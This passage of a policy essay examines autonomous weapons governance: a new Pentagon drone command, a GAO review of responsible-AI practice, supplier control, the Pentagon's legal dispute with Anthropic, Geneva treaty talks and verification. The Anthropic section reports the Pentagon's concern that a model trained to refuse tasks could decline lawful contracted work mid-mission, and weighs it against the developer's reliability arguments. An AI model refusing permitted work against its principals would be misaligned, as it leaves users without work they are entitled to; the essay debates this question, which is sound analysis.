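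The approved mission is to integrate the armed forces and industry so that they can "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" while "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy weapons with cheap ones. It does not mention keeping the weapons within limits. Any short mission statement leaves things out, and the command's weapons would still need the directive's reviews. But officers tend to earn promotion for what their organisation measures, and the command will find it easier to count drones than to count the times a drone was right not to attack.

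The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, created in late 2025 to buy and develop autonomous weapons, began with a budget of $225 million, according to CSIS. For 2027, the Pentagon requested about $54 billion for the group, 240 times as much.

A new command of this kind needs legislation, which gives Congress a chance to attach conditions. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* raises doubts about whether Congress will pass it this year. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November and will run the defence committees from January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). However, the Project Agincourt memo says that if Congress does not act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Much of the command may therefore already be in place when Congress debates the conditions.

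### How carefully the Pentagon is building its AI

Horowitz's argument depends on the armed forces checking that their weapons are reliable. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which surveyed ten officials involved in building ten Pentagon AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations. Four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.

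These are ten projects out of more than 300. Some were at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least first steps to follow the principles. The principles are also only a memo, which officials can ignore more easily than a directive. The staffing figures are stronger evidence that the Pentagon did not put reliability first. It authorised ten posts in the division that helps projects apply the principles, but by February it had filled only three and was unlikely to fill the rest.

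The memo on counter-drone weapons of 28 September gives officials an incentive to approve their use. According to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, any official who refuses a request to use such a weapon must record the reasons and send them to a joint task force. If an official makes no decision within 30 days, the requester notifies the secretary's office. An official who approves a request has no comparable duty to explain. These weapons mostly attack small drones, so the risk is lower than with a weapon that hunts for radars, but officials who approve other weapons might respond to the same incentives in the same way.

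Lawmakers of both parties have tried to fix some limits in law. The Senate's defence bill for 2027 would forbid the military from letting AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, and from planning attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also write some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law and make the Pentagon report incidents to Congress. NOTUS points out that the bill does not explain what the human judgment would consist of, so it would give a vague standard the force of law. Any later loosening would be slower, because only Congress can repeal a law, whereas an official can rewrite a directive.

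So far the Pentagon has sped up approvals but has not publicly lowered the standard that a weapon must meet. This record partly supports both arguments. Officials cite rivals as a reason to hurry, which fits the competitive argument, but they have not announced any weapon that attacks people without human involvement.

### What China, Russia and Ukraine have said and done

China's published position would ban few autonomous weapons. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and listed five characteristics of them. Such a weapon is lethal, works without any human involvement throughout its task, cannot be stopped once it starts, kills indiscriminately, and can learn beyond what people expect. The paper appears to require all five, so a drone with an off switch would not be banned. China has fought no major war since 1979, so nobody can compare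 this policy with its conduct in combat.

Russia has argued in Geneva that existing law is enough and that each state should decide for itself how to keep control of its weapons. CSIS describes Russia as free of the ethical and regulatory limits that Western countries have, and as the country closest to a fully autonomous drone, with its V2U. But the CSIS paper says at one point that nobody has fielded a drone that is autonomous from start to finish, and later that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". This contradiction matters because the paper uses the second claim to argue for American haste. A government that believes a rival has dropped its limits may drop its own, even if the belief is false.

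Mykhailo Fedorov, a Ukrainian official who later became defence minister, said in 2023 that fully autonomous drones were a logical next step. CSIS reports that a typical strike by one small piloted drone on either side of the war in Ukraine still takes three to six people, including a commander who decides on the attack.

Russia and Ukraine have been under more pressure to loosen their limits than any other countries, and after more than four years of war people still choose most of the targets. This could be because commanders want to stay in control, as Horowitz would expect, or because the software is not good enough yet. If either army handed the choice of targets to software that still made frequent mistakes, that would distinguish between the explanations, because the competitive argument predicts it and Horowitz's does not. Outsiders would need error rates to recognise this, and neither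 army publishes them.

### Suppliers as agents

A government that keeps its own limits may still depend on a company to build them into a weapon. *The Competence-Control Tradeoff in Military AI Innovation* (Kruck and Johansen 2025) applies the tradeoff in its title, which political scientists also call the "governor's dilemma", to autonomous weapons. A state hires private experts because they can do something it cannot. The more competent they are, the harder it is to check their work or replace them, and the better they can bargain. The state can regain control by dictating the design or demanding to own the code, but then it may lose the best firms or keep them from using their skills.

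In the invented case, suppose the air force can choose between two drone makers. The first maker's software wrongly accepts 1 per cent of the objects that resemble a radar, but the maker will not show anyone its code and can change the software remotely. The second maker hands over everything, but its software wrongly accepts 5 per cent. In a search area with 40 such objects, the first maker's drones declare an average of 0.4 false targets per search and the second's declare 2. The government has to choose between tighter control over its supplier and a weapon that makes a fifth as many mistakes.

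It could make the choice less stark by buying from both, so that neither can dictate terms to it. The White House wants something similar. In NSPM-11, it blames earlier governments for depending on single vendors and orders agencies to bring in advanced models from several companies quickly. CSIS goes further and says that the state should own the software that directs its drones, because a private company should not own a capability this important, just as it should not own the nuclear arsenal. Private firms would still develop the software, so the government might not be able to maintain it without them.

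### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The clearest recent case involves Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude AI models. It had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the company's account of how the dispute began. The department started using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy, and that September it insisted on "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in January 2026 Hegseth ordered that all AI suppliers accept "any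 lawful use" of their models.

On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. The war with Iran began the next day, and according to NOTUS, Claude helped to organise the first day's attacks. If so, the Pentagon used a supplier's technology in combat a day after the president had ordered it to stop. One would expect this from Kruck and Johansen's trade-off, because a competent supplier is hard to replace overnight. The Pentagon later gave itself 180 days to remove the company's products.

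On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that the use of Claude in military systems created a "significant supply chain risk". This barred contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. He relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged him in two courts.

In August a federal judge in California set aside the declaration under one of the laws. That law defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and the judge found that a company enforcing the terms of its contract in good faith did not meet that definition. The judge also ruled that the department had violated Anthropic's right to free speech.

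On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the declaration under the other law, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude's design by training it to refuse certain tasks. The judges said they had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but that the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They also thought it reasonable for the department to fear that the company might change Claude so that it would not perform tasks the contract allowed.

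Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to reconsider. It argued that the ruling had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could be used against any government contractor, and that the declaration punished it for its statements on AI safety. In late November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by then, so the September ruling still stood.

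NSPM-11 uses contracts to try to prevent a similar dispute. The White House requires agencies to make sure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that the armed forces depend on. Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year, but must report each exception to two of the president's assistants within 30 days.

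In the invented case, this would stop the drone maker from switching off the drones because it disapproved of the war. It would also stop the maker from quietly correcting the software after learning that the seeker confuses airport radars with military ones. The maker would have to tell the government and wait for approval. A government should usually want this, since an unannounced change might introduce a new fault, but someone has to answer the maker quickly.

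### Who should set the limits on a supplier's product

The Pentagon argues that voters choose the government but not its suppliers. If a supplier can decide which lawful missions its software will support, it becomes a second political authority that the public cannot remove. Soldiers might also discover that a model won't do part of a task when they have no time to find a substitute. A pilot who refuses an order, by contrast, can explain why and take the consequences. The department has also said that people and the chain of command are responsible for the lawful use of an AI tool, which leaves the software no role in judging what is lawful.

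Anthropic's case rests partly on its knowledge of its own product, because a maker has seen its software fail in more ways than a buyer has. According to NDTV, the company insisted that its technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. Anthropic stated its restrictions openly before the department objected, and the department was free to buy from someone else. The company also argued in court that enforcing a contract's terms is not sabotage.

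Each side has a good answer to part of the other's case. The Pentagon can reply that Anthropic's technical knowledge justifies warning about reliability but not vetoing uses, especially surveillance, which is mainly a question of law and values. Anthropic's supporters can reply that "lawful" is a weak limit when the executive interprets the law for itself, in secret, and can rewrite the directive. Punishing a supplier that admits its product's weaknesses may also discourage other suppliers from disclosing theirs, which would worsen the problem of hidden information. But the Pentagon has some reason to fear restrictions that a company trains into a model, because officials cannot find them by reading a file, as they could with a stored map.

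The courts have ruled on what two procurement laws mean and whether the department broke constitutional rules, but not on who should set limits on autonomous weapons. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official, lists the developer, the executive, the courts and Congress as candidates, and prefers Congress. He wants lawmakers to put the revised weapons rules into law once the Pentagon issues them. That would answer the objection that nobody elected the company, and keep a later president from dropping the limit alone. The weakness of this plan is that Congress is slow. It usually passes one defence act a year, and Rounds told NOTUS that any policy on AI may be out of date within six months.

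### The talks in Geneva

A treaty could in principle remove the dilemma by binding all the rivals to the same limits. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also includes Amended Protocol II on land mines. In September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on "elements for an instrument", which Human Rights Watch described as a possible basis for negotiations. Drafts the group discussed in 2025 would have had states restrict the target types, duration, area and scale of an attack, which are mostly the limits that engineers find easiest to turn into settings.

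Human Rights Watch and its allies wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. The conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. According to Anews, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had supported a call for negotiations at the General Assembly a month earlier.

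Under the convention, states decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal. Anews does not name the states that blocked a binding mandate, and the result does not show how many objected. Past votes give some indication of which states they were. The United States and Russia voted against a 2025 General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, and both have resisted a binding treaty for years. Human Rights Watch says more generally that some states have used the consensus rule to block progress.

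The 163 states could negotiate a treaty without the objectors, as the states that banned anti-personnel mines did in 1997. Such a treaty might shame other countries into restraint. But it would not bind the two militaries most worried about each other, and the 2025 withdrawals from the mine ban suggest that members that border a non-member may leave when they feel threatened.

### What outsiders could check

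Rivals can sometimes keep to mutual limits without a treaty if they expect to face each other for years and can tell when the other side cheats. Return to the values in the first table. A government that secretly drops its limits gets 4 a year instead of 3 until the enemy finds out. After that both drop them and get 2 a year. Cheating therefore gains 1 a year before discovery and loses 1 a year afterwards. If each year counts for *w* times as much as the year before, and discovery takes *k* years, cheating does not pay as long as

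*w*ᵏ ≥ 0.5.

With *w* = 0.9, restraint can survive if discovery takes up to six years. A government that fears losing a war soon will care less about later years, so its *w* will be lower. With *w* = 0.7, restraint can survive only if discovery takes no more than a year.

Violations of limits on autonomous weapons are slow to discover. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't see the setting that determines whether a drone waits for a person's approval or chooses its own targets. Someone could change that setting the day after an inspection, so inspectors would learn little about how the drone is used later. Enemies can sometimes take captured drones apart, as Ukraine did with the V2U, or notice attacks in places where jamming should have cut every link. Both give clues about what a weapon can do, but much weaker evidence about what its users set it to do.

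Publishing the American rules helps because it gives rivals less reason to imagine worse ones. Anyone in Moscow or Beijing can read the current version of Directive 3000.09. Secrecy removes this advantage. The latest public edition of the targeting doctrine, for example, dates from 2018, according to NDTV. The Pentagon also says little about how it applies its rules. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that when a reporter asked about the reviews of particular weapons, a spokesperson said the department could not comment.

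Congress can see more than the public. The 2026 defence act has a section on notifying lawmakers when the Pentagon waives the directive's reviews, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. This lets Congress check whether the executive is following its own procedure, provided the procedure survives the revision. The notifications give foreign governments no information, and neither China nor Russia has a legislature that could check its executive in the same way.

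Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who support a ban, suggested in 2013 how states might prove their restraint without revealing secrets. A state would keep a sealed record of each attack, including the sensor images and the operator's command. It would publish only a short digital fingerprint of the record, which would reveal nothing about the contents but would no longer match the record if anyone altered it. If another state later claimed that a machine had attacked without human approval, inspectors could ask for the record of that attack and compare it with the fingerprint.

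Such a record could show that somebody gave an order, but not whether they spent 20 seconds or 20 minutes on it. A state could also leave an embarrassing attack out of the records. Inspectors would notice the gap only if they had other evidence of the attack, such as wreckage or a complaint from a neutral neighbour.
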